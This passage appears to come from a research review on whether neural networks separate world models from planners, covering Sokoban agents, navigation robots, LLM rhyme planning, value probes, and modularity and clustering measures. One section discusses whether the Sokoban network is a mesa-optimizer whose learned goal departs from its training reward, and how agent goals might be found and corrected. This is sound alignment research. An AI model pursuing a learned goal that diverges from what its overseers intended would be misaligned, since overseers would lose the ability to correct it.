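Of the four tests for separate parts, the plan clearly passes readout and use. The best evidence of selective damage comes from removing the kernels between "down" and "right", after which the network could no longer choose between two paths but still represented both. This is what we should see if the planner were damaged and the world model intact. But the experiment used one purpose-built level, had no random damage for comparison, and separated only the last step of planning from the rest. The opposite experiment would be hard to interpret, because weakening the extension kernels would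 stop paths from growing and also stop value from travelling along them, so a fall in performance couldn't be assigned to either role.

Some evidence suggests that the network reuses its planning rules in new situations. It still forms sensible plans when a level has extra boxes or when walls appear halfway through. On much larger boards, paths fade before they connect, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the main recurrent kernels by 1.2 partly fixes this. The network could then solve a zigzag level up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. With a factor of 1.4 on a larger board, the plan got stuck in a loop. The kernels have learned something general about moving boxes, and because a convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, the network, unlike Othello-GPT, doesn't need a separate rule for each square. Where the architecture doesn't force this sharing, the network has separate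 copies of the rule for different directions, for different layers, and for boxes and the agent.

These experiments all changed the level but kept the goal the same. A stronger test, like the one with the blue square in the maze, would edit the network's target signals to mark an ordinary square as a target. Even if that worked, it wouldn't show that the path-building machinery contains a world model separate from its method of valuing paths.

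### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal, an idea that matters for inner alignment. Taufeeque and colleagues say that such systems definitely exist, because their network is one. They argue that it has an internal planning process and a learned value function that ignores path length, a harmless difference from the training reward.

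The claim is reasonable if "optimise" means building several candidate paths, weakening those that fail and acting on the strongest. The network's mechanisms do all of this, which resolves much of the doubt the group raised in its 2024 paper. Under that paper's definition of search, it is still unclear whether the network evaluates the predicted outcomes of its plans or only checks that the plans connect.

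The claim is weaker if a mesa-optimizer must have a goal that can be located in the network. The preference for putting boxes on targets is partly in the encoder's kernels, which start paths at targets, and partly in the signals that end paths there. The preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow. The mismatch with the reward is also hard to interpret, because it appeared when the researchers put half-built paths into the network that it might never produce by itself. In ordinary levels, the fastest path to connect is usually also the shortest, so the network behaves as if it valued short paths.

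Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents if those agents also search internally. The Sokoban network offers some support for this, since its planning is understandable. But Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search requires a single goal that can be replaced, and this network doesn't have one. Making it take path length into account would probably require changing the kernels that build the paths.

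### One small network, partly explained

The explanation of this 1.29-million-parameter network is still incomplete. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the known mechanisms don't account for when it switches. Shifting the agent's starting position by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, which a plain extension rule wouldn't produce. The researchers attribute some of this to heuristics in channels they can't yet interpret.

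The labels are approximate too. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's later moves. The correlation was 66% for box channels and 51% for agent channels, compared with less than 20% when they used the contents of the board alone. They regard the 66% and 51% figures as lower bounds, since a simple linear prediction misses rejected plans and gradual changes in strength.

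They traced the mechanism in only one network, but they expect other DRCs trained on Sokoban to learn the same algorithm because separately trained copies behave alike. The algorithm also relies on conditions that few tasks share. Every arrow has a natural place on the grid, every push affects only nearby squares, and boxes and targets are obvious starting points for paths. Even under these conditions, training produced a transition rule, a plan and a way of ranking plans that share most of their weights and activations.

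## Does the same structure appear outside board games and puzzles?

Sokoban is played on a grid, so the network could store its plan as directions tied to squares. A robot crossing an office has no such grid, and a language model shopping online has even less spatial structure to use. Researchers in these settings also often don't know the correct state or the best plan, so they have less to check their probes against.

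### Foraging in an open world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated wilderness of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where it has eaten them, and after each death it starts again in a new arena. The reward at each step is

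R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where the sign of a number is +1, 0 or −1. The agent therefore earns most by keeping all four reserves above half, with no separate reward for exploring or planning. Its network has a recurrent layer of 512 units. In the main experiments, training also required the network to report its position relative to where it started.

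The researchers first analysed the agents' behaviour with methods from animal research. In a new arena, the agents made widening loops from the starting point, then walked directly between food patches they had found. A regression on 7,978 choices showed that they favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and avoided those with more predators. This suggests memory but doesn't establish planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan acknowledge in a 2026 article with the same title that an agent walking towards food might be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic.

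To look for plans in the network, they trained a linear decoder for each time offset Δ:

predicted position at time t + Δ = A h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of recurrent activations at time t, and the decoder learns A and b. The decoder predicted where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later more accurately than a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. The researchers regard this as strong evidence of planning.

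A decoder might predict an agent's future position without finding a plan, though. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go further east, and these agents often return to the middle, so the present position alone helps predict the future one. A decoder given only the agent's position and direction of travel would be a better comparison than average movement.

The position code also depended on the extra training task. Without that task, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers inferred planning from behaviour and decoding. They didn't test whether editing the decoded future position would change where the agent went, so this is much weaker evidence than the edits that rerouted the Sokoban agent.

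The evidence for separate parts is weaker still. Decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, with less overlap at longer offsets. The split was clearer when the researchers removed about 90% of a network's weights during training. But this split is in how the decoders weight the units, and no experiment tested whether damaging one set would leave the other's function intact.

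### A robot that forecasts its own motion

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's controller by reinforcement learning in simulation and analysed 262 episodes on a real robot. The controller receives camera images, distance readings, the goal's coordinates and two estimates of the robot's position. Three times a second, it chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed.

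A real robot takes time to reach a commanded speed. When the simulator included this delay, the robot later reached its goal in 92.5% of real episodes, compared with only 10% when the simulated robot changed speed instantly.

The researchers suspected that the controller had learned something like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. In a simplified form, it alternates between two steps:

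prediction = last estimate + expected movement

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The first step is open-loop forecasting, which uses a model of motion and no sensor readings. The second step corrects the forecast with sensor readings, and K, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight they get.

To test this, the researchers changed the simulated robot's physics or added noise to its odometry, the position estimate from its wheels. They compared the sizes of these changes by measuring how many metres each one shifted the robot's path over the same five-second sequences of commands. Noisy odometry did the most harm, but changes in how quickly and smoothly the robot responded did almost as much. The controller therefore depends on both its sensors and the motion it was trained with. However, this doesn't show that it forecasts its motion, because a reflex such as "brake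 one metre from a wall" involves no forecast and would also fail on a robot that brakes more slowly.

Probes provide more direct evidence. A linear probe on the controller's recurrent memory predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an average error of 0.77 metres, in simulated buildings that weren't used in training. A second probe reduced the error to 0.44 metres, but it also received the goal and the command given just before the predicted moment, so it had information about the future route. When the researchers ran the controller's own memory update forward without new observations, a trained probe read the position with an error of 0.56 metres. This is a partial test of reuse, because the network normally updates its memory only as observations arrive.

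None of this separates a world model from a plan. Predicting where the robot will be requires both a model of how it moves and the commands it will give. Janny and colleagues use the same forecasts as evidence for both.

A probing network also reconstructed a map of the surrounding three-by-three-metre area from the same memory, and the map matched the real building well even around doors and transparent walls. The robot's sensors already measure nearby distances, so a probe on the raw readings would help show how much the memory adds. The critic, a value function the designers included for training, also takes this memory as input. In one episode, people blocked a doorway and the robot tried another way round. The critic's estimate fell below zero as the robot got stuck near some glass panels, then jumped when the robot turned back. But the critic doesn't choose commands, so its estimate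 could change along with the robot's strategy without causing the change.

The memory matters, since erasing it every three seconds reduced the robot's success rate from 100% to 75%. The 100% rate itself required erasing the memory within two metres of the goal. Without that, the robot succeeded only 40% of the time. Because the experiments erased the memory only as a whole, they can't show whether the motion model, the map and the plan are separable.

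The robot study strengthens the case that training can produce a motion model outside games, at least over a few seconds. But Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans, and they describe a "tunnel vision" in which the robot commits to long routes that a person would quickly reject.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Writing a rhyming couplet is a small planning problem for a language model, because the second line has to make sense and end with the right sound. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves it. They used interpretable features, much like those that Lin and colleagues later used on a chess network. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing one word's features there and adding another's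 changed how the line ended, while the same edit elsewhere in the text had no effect.

Later studies differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes implicit planning as a universal mechanism, found in models with as few as one billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

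*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, which requires the representation of a planned word to help produce both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple sentences. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and removing such features changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

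The rhyme results strengthen the case for look-ahead because the best of them come from causal tests outside games. They provide much less evidence about world models, because a rhyme word is a target for the end of a line, and none of these experiments shows a model predicting what would follow from several possible lines and choosing the best one.

### Values that agents don't act on

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such evaluations in language models acting as agents. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks. In the first, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The second is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits an instruction.

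The agents often went back and forth between the same squares or pages. On the grid, the smallest model did this at least once in 81.2% of its attempts and reached the goal in only 12.6%. Ignorance of the map doesn't seem to be the reason, because linear probes identified squares as free, blocked or unknown with 96% to 98% accuracy in the two larger models. This shows that the information reached the activations, which is not very surprising when the prompt contains the map.

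The researchers then looked for the value of each possible move. On the grid, they defined it as

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s_a is the square that move a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route between them on the map so far, with unknown squares counted as free. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the final rewards. Linear probes learned to rank the moves or products from activations recorded before the model chose.

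| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In at least a third of decisions, the probe could identify the better option from the agent's activations while the agent chose a worse one. Leela's forgotten chess puzzles show a similar gap, but there the evaluation came from an output that the designers had built. Here the researchers had to train the probe on correct answers, so the probe may have computed part of the evaluation itself. On the grid, when the agent needed a detour, the probe did better than a crude distance rule that ignores obstacles, so such a rule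 is an unlikely explanation. A stricter test would be to train an identical probe on the raw map, the kind of control Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make the agents follow these values. Pushing the activations along the probe's own directions had small and inconsistent effects. They then developed a second method, Natural Value Transport, which starts from how activations change when values change. On the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. They fitted a matrix B so that

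Δh ≈ B Δv

where Δv is the change in the decoded values and Δh is the change in activations. To steer the agent towards a better move, they multiplied B by the desired change in values and added the result to the activations. This shifted its preferences more consistently, especially in later layers, and edits of the same size in random directions did not have the same effect.

With this steering, the number of grids solved out of 100 rose from 14 to 30 for the smallest model, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS and from 59 to 68 for the largest. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers also replacing illegal moves with the legal move that the probe ranked highest. WebShop didn't have this complication, and average rewards still rose, most for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452.

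These results support a distinction between having value information and using it, but they don't isolate an evaluator. The paired grid prompts differ in the map as well as in the values, so part of the edit's effect may come from signaling that a square is blocked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt change may alter more than value. This seriously limits what the results can show about modules, because an edit that mixes the map with the values can't establish that the network keeps them separate.

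### States and plans in words

Other recent studies of language-model agents have also used grids. According to Luo and colleagues, Martorell (2025) and Arghal and colleagues (2026) examined how grid-world agents represent the layout, their own state and multi-step plans. Okcu and colleagues (2026) combined state probes with value estimates to study gaps between agents' beliefs and actions.

Values are harder to define in WebShop than on a grid. A product's value depends on what the same model does next, so a good product can score badly if the model tends to make mistakes after clicking on it. Luo and colleagues also left out search queries because they couldn't list every query an agent might type. Plans are even harder to label. A plan like "compare the two cheapest, then check the reviews" doesn't correspond to a square or an arrow, and an agent could carry it out through many different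 sequences of clicks.

Language models can also plan in writing. Once a model has written a plan, the text becomes part of its input, and a probe may only be detecting that text. Luo and colleagues avoided this by recording activations before the model wrote any reasoning or action. Their results therefore don't cover evaluations that a model would work out in text, where it might correct a bad first choice.

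Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied agents whose state is entirely in text. One call to a language model reads a written description of the world and chooses an action, and another then updates the description. The tasks run in simulators, so the researchers could compare the description with the true state at every step. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent solved every object-moving puzzle with five rooms, containers and items to track, and none with 20 or more.

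Song and Cai then examined failed runs near the point where success dropped sharply. The description became badly wrong before the first illegal action in 71% to 78% of these runs, usually about two steps earlier, and after it in at most 3%. Their agents had to maintain their own map, whereas Luo and colleagues' prompts supplied an up-to-date one. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Luo's results, in which agents chose badly despite having an accurate map. An agent can also make many poor but legal moves before an illegal one, so planning may have gone wrong before the first illegal action.

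Song and Cai's agent keeps its world model separate from its planner, since the description can be read, corrected or passed to another model. But the researchers created this separation by dividing the work between calls, so it is not evidence that training produces a similar division inside the language model.

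## Do trained networks split into clusters of connected neurons?

The studies discussed so far started with a function, such as storing a board or a plan, and looked for it in a network's activations. Researchers can also look for structural modularity by dividing the neurons into groups using only the weights, then studying what each group does. This way, they don't have to guess in advance what the modules do.

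### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a simple feedforward network into a graph by making every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them:

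A_ij = |w_ij|

The graph leaves out the signs of the weights, the direction signals travel, and the neurons' biases. In a convolutional network, each node is a channel, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel that connects them.

A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up one fraction for each group:

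n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges leaving the group) / (volume of the group)

A low value means that the groups are well separated. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with one of each on the left and one of each on the right. Weights between neurons on the same side are 1, and weights that cross over are 0.1. If the left side is one group and the right side the other, four edges cross between them, so each group has a cut of 0.4. Each group's input and output have a degree of 1.1 and its hidden unit has a degree of 2.2, for a volume of 4.4. Then

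n-cut = 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 ≈ 0.18

If all eight weights are 0.55 instead, the volumes stay the same, but each cut rises to 2.2 and the n-cut to 1.0. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. This share is 9% for the divided network and 50% for the uniform one.

Newman's modularity, Q, is another common measure. It compares the weight inside each group with the amount expected if neurons kept their degrees but connected at random:

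Q = Σ [ (weight inside the group) / W − (volume of the group / 2W)² ]

where W is the total weight of all the edges. A high Q means well-separated groups. The divided network scores 0.41 and the uniform one scores 0. To compute an n-cut, researchers have to choose the number of groups, whereas a search for the highest Q also settles how many there are.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to check them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one in four steps:

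1. Put the edge weights in a table A and the degrees in a diagonal table D, and compute L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. An eigenvector u satisfies Lu = λu for some number λ, its eigenvalue, and assigns one number to each neuron. When λ is small, strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
3. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
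4. Group neurons that lie close together in that space with a standard algorithm called k-means.

In the divided network, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron. The second, with an eigenvalue of 0.18, is +1 for neurons on the left and −1 for those on the right, so k-means recovers the two sides.

### Why the weights have to be shuffled

A clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any graph, including a random one. A network with a few large weights and many small ones can also have a low n-cut by chance, wherever the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this 50 times. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled versions.

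The six-neuron network would fail this comparison however neatly it is divided. Each of its layers has two weights of 1 and two of 0.1, which gives the network 36 possible arrangements. Six of these have an n-cut of 0.18, so one shuffle in six would match the original. Larger networks have so many arrangements that a close match by luck is unlikely.

Comparing a network's n-cut before and after shuffling can't reveal a split between a world model in the early layers and a planner in the late layers. Shuffling doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so the n-cut of that division would stay exactly the same. The comparison can only detect groups that divide neurons within a layer.

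Filan and colleagues normally used 12 clusters, and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10. But with two clusters, none of the 40 networks they tested was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. This may be because the best way to split a layered network in two is often between early and late layers, and the shuffled networks can be split there nearly as well.

### Early measurements on image classifiers

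Filan and colleagues measured networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) or larger photographs (ImageNet). They trained many of them with pruning, which removed the smallest weights in stages until 90% were gone, or with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table shows the average share of a cluster's connections that lead out of it, which is the n-cut divided by 12.

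| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned, dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned, dropout | 86% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
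| VGG (16 layers), small photographs, pruned | 68% | 30% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (16 layers), small photographs, pruned, dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles, but only slightly. Even with pruning and dropout, 70% of a typical cluster's connections lead outside it, so the clusters are far from being separate modules. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It used four clusters and 320 shuffles for each network. Without dropout, 7 of 10 networks trained on digits, all 10 trained on clothing and only 1 of 10 trained on small photographs were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. Five of the photograph networks were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, all 10 digit networks, all 10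 clothing networks and 9 of 10 photograph networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffles.

Six large pretrained ImageNet networks were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though some margins were again small. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of a cluster's connections led out of it, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. Inception-V3 had the lowest share, 24.2%, but its shuffled versions had 24.5%. Almost all of its clusterability therefore comes from the parallel branches its designers built in rather than from training.

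In the pruned VGG trained without dropout, the shuffled networks were much more clusterable than the trained one. An n-cut can become very low when a few small groups of neurons lose nearly all their connections to the rest, and scattering a small number of large weights at random could create many such groups. Filan and colleagues had a similar problem with some trained networks. They felt the low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

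They suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits side by side in each image. In one version the digits matched and the network had to name them, while in the other they were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The sum task rewards processing each half separately. All five pruned networks trained on it were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, by a wide margin, compared with three of five on the naming task. But in another experiment, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were less clusterable than networks trained on the lines alone, which goes against the idea.

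A further experiment makes the clusters harder to interpret as modules. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 such images memorised every label, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffled versions, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. So clusters accompany learning, but they form even when there are no objects to recognise and no subtasks to divide up.

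### Do the clusters do different jobs?

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested what the clusters do. It compared a cluster's neurons in one layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

For the lesion test, they cut off each group by setting its weights to zero. If accuracy fell more than it did for random groups, the cluster was important. If accuracy fell much more for some kinds of image than for others, the cluster specialised in those kinds. For the feature test, they used an algorithm to construct an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the group's neurons detect related things.

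To combine the results, they ranked each cluster against its random groups and converted the ranks p₁ to p_n, as fractions between 0 and 1, into a Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ log p_i

Clusters that are no different from random groups would score about 0.98. Higher scores mean that unusually many clusters rank near the top. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

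| Network | Importance | Specialised by kind of image | Shared visual feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.13 | not reported |

An unusually large number of clusters were important, though the typical cluster often wasn't. In the VGG trained on small photographs, the average cluster mattered less than a random group of neurons. Clusters also tended to respond to shared visual features, but hardly any set-up showed that they specialised in particular kinds of image. In VGG-16, damaging a cluster affected the different kinds of image more evenly than damaging random neurons did.

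These tests provide some evidence that clusters based on weights alone pick out neurons that work together. But they fall far short of showing the selective damage that would separate a world model from a planner. The lesion tests measured performance on a single task, so a cluster could be important simply because everything else depends on it. The comparison across kinds of image came closest to testing selectivity, and it mostly failed. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to find groups worth studying, and it doesn't identify what a group computes.

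### Neurons that respond alike but act differently

Clusters can also be based on what neurons do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared two ways of measuring how similar neurons are in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to the input, for example whether their activations rise and fall together, while downstream measures compare how neurons affect the output or the loss.

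Upstream and downstream measures can group the same pair of neurons differently. Suppose two neurons in the maze agent both become active when there is ice to the right, but one affects only the forecast of the landing square and the other affects only the choice of move. An upstream measure would put them in the same cluster, and a downstream measure would separate them.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small digit classifiers, kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy, and searched for the clusters with the highest Q under each of eight similarity measures. The four upstream measures produced largely the same clusters, as did the four downstream measures, but the clusters from the two families had little in common. Much of this difference already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

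A world model is defined mainly by what is upstream of it, since its activations should follow the state of the world. A planner is defined partly by what is downstream of it, since its plans have to influence what the agent does. There may therefore be no single clustering that finds both, and a researcher who reports "the modules" of a network has already chosen which kind of similarity to group neurons by.

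Lange and colleagues also tested dropout, which they had expected to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it raised Q more than any other change to training they tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. The neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because this lets the network keep working when some are switched off. They suggest that the same process may explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in the earlier work. If so, the higher clusterability there reflects redundancy rather than a division of labour.

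### When Q gives the wrong answer

Q can be positive when there are no modules. In a network with four layers of equal size and identical weights between neighbouring layers, grouping the first two layers together and the last two together puts two thirds of the weight inside the groups, so Q is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. Q is positive here because the random connections it uses for comparison include edges within a layer and between distant layers, which this network can't have. Lange and colleagues raise a related objection to using Q for clusters of neurons that behave similarly. Q's baseline comes from random graph theory, and it isn't obvious that it describes how much similarity between neurons to expect by chance.

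Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, show where a version of Q breaks down. They group the neurons of a layer by which later neurons they connect to, and score a grouping by the distances within each group, so that lower is better:

M = Σ [ A_ii − (Σ_j A_ij)² ]

where A_ij is the share of all the distance that lies between groups i and j. If every neuron is in one group, M is always 0, because both terms equal 1. If every neuron is in its own group, the distances within groups are all zero and only the negative term remains, so M can never be above 0. The measure can therefore prefer complete separation regardless of the real structure. In one of their networks, four inputs clearly belonged together, but M was lowest when each was a separate group. In a densely connected network, M was 0 for every possible number of groups. Patil and colleagues had to add a separate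 statistical test for these two extremes.

The standard Q has the same two fixed points, but a higher Q is better, so its bias goes the other way. Putting all the neurons in one group always scores 0, and putting each neuron in its own group scores less than 0, so the second grouping can never have the highest Q.

Patil and colleagues also found that networks can learn a task with two independent parts without splitting into two. They trained networks on a logical function with four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two outputs only on the other two inputs. To measure how strongly each input was connected to each output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path between them and added up the results. In networks with one hidden layer, the connections between unrelated inputs and outputs were clearly weaker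 than those between related ones. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they weren't, although every network computed the function perfectly. The signals between unrelated inputs and outputs must have cancelled out or been too weak to change an answer. After repeated pruning, the separation appeared in the deeper networks too.

### Newer measurements on transformers

The early results come from image classifiers that are several years old and mostly very small. Later studies apply similar ideas to transformers, but usually build the graph from something other than raw weights.

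*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a graph of the 144 attention heads in the 2019 language model GPT-2. An edge joins two heads if at least one of three channels between them passes a selection step. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and divides into five communities, with a Q of 0.283. Ten repeat searches from random starting points found mostly similar communities, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. This Q is hard to judge without the value for shuffled graphs, because even a uniform layered network can score above zero.

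All five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, were in the same community every time. Two of the heads that copy a person's name to the output were also always in that community, but a third never was. So the communities only partly match known functions.

Other researchers group neurons by their effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the overlaps between the neurons that matter for each of 46 tasks sort the tasks into four domains. Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording, but prompt similarity recovered the domains less well than neuron overlap did. This is evidence for functional specialisation between broad kinds of task, but it doesn't show whether a world model and a planner are separate, because both would be at work in the same task.

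*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without specifying their function in advance. It found thousands, with functions such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. It also tested whether such groups were both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed this test on 10.3% of new prompts. This is better evidence of reusable parts than a high Q, but it covers a small minority of the model's behaviour, and the parts are much smaller than a world model or a planner.

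### What a weight graph would miss in a planner

These studies measured image classifiers, small logical functions and language models. They didn't include the Sokoban agent or Leela, where researchers have already located parts of a plan, so they don't show whether a known planner would form a cluster. The Sokoban agent would be a good test because researchers have labeled most of its 96 channels. But there are reasons to expect it to score poorly on clustering even if its parts have different functions.

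The graph of a convolutional network reduces each kernel to one number, discarding the positions of the weights within it. Kernels that copy a value one square to the right are part of the Sokoban agent's transition model, but the graph gives them the same number as kernels that would leave the value in place. Each channel also covers the whole board, so two boxes in opposite corners share the same nodes even if their paths never interact.

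Discarding signs causes another problem. The agent's "down" and "right" channels suppress each other through negative weights. In a graph of absolute values, these weights count as strong connections and would put rival plans in the same cluster. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how transformers process rare words, avoids this with a signed version of Q. It scores positive and negative edges separately and subtracts the second score from the first, so strong negative weights inside a group lower the result.

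Residual networks, which include ResNets and transformers such as Leela's, are even harder to analyze this way because each layer adds its output to a running total available to all later layers. Hod and colleagues treat a channel that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each of them, so their graph doesn't record that these neurons carry the same signal. Representing the running total as a single set of nodes instead would connect almost everything to everything else.

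Suppose the running total has two numbers. Component A adds 1 to both. Component B reads the first minus the second, and component C reads the first plus the second. B receives 1 − 1 = 0 from A, and C receives 1 + 1 = 2. Only C can respond to A, but all the weights have an absolute value of 1, so the graph connects A to B as strongly as A to C.

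## Can functions be separate when neurons are not?

Clustering assigns each neuron to a single group, which makes sense only if each neuron has one function. In many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Two functions can share all their neurons and still be independent if each uses its own direction in activation space.

The map variable m and the plan variable p have this arrangement in the two-neuron example, where a₁ = m + p and a₂ = m − p. Their directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so a rotation is enough to give each variable its own axis.

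### Earlier searches with weight masks

One way around shared neurons is to examine individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that a neuron can be a mere wire, which two functions share even though they compute with different weights. They took trained networks, froze the weights and gave each one a switch:

w′_i = b_i × w_i

Here b_i is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it. They then trained only the switches, on examples that need a single function. Gradient descent can't gradually adjust something that is either 0 or 1, so it adjusts a number l_i that sets the probability of keeping the weight. The loss is

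loss = error on the chosen function + α Σ l_i

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so the weights that remain are roughly those the function needs. The final pattern of switches is called a mask. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the others, which tests whether other functions depend on the removed weights.

In one experiment, the networks had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. Addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the input and output, which suggests some specialisation. In another, the networks had to do two additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. They learned two adders, although one could have done both sums. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the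 weights for the second sum had the opposite effect.

This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same function, which shows that two parts can be separate without doing different jobs. Csordás and colleagues suspect the networks duplicate the adder because sharing it is hard to learn. To share it, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, using weights that also have to do calculations.

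They found similar duplication when a network learned to classify digits whose pixels had been scrambled in several different ways. It could have learned a new first layer for each scramble and reused the rest, but it shared few weights until it ran out of free ones.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the weights behind each part of a single task. Their image networks had to find the odd one out of four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The researchers trained one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then removed each set of weights in turn. In many of their image and grammar tasks, removing the weights for one condition impaired performance on that condition more than on the other.

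In a task that combined contact with the number of shapes, however, only the weights for contact were separable. Three of the patterns, including the one for number, didn't differ significantly from what the same procedure found in networks with random weights, so the search for masks can itself produce some apparent structure.

### Networks that learn many tasks

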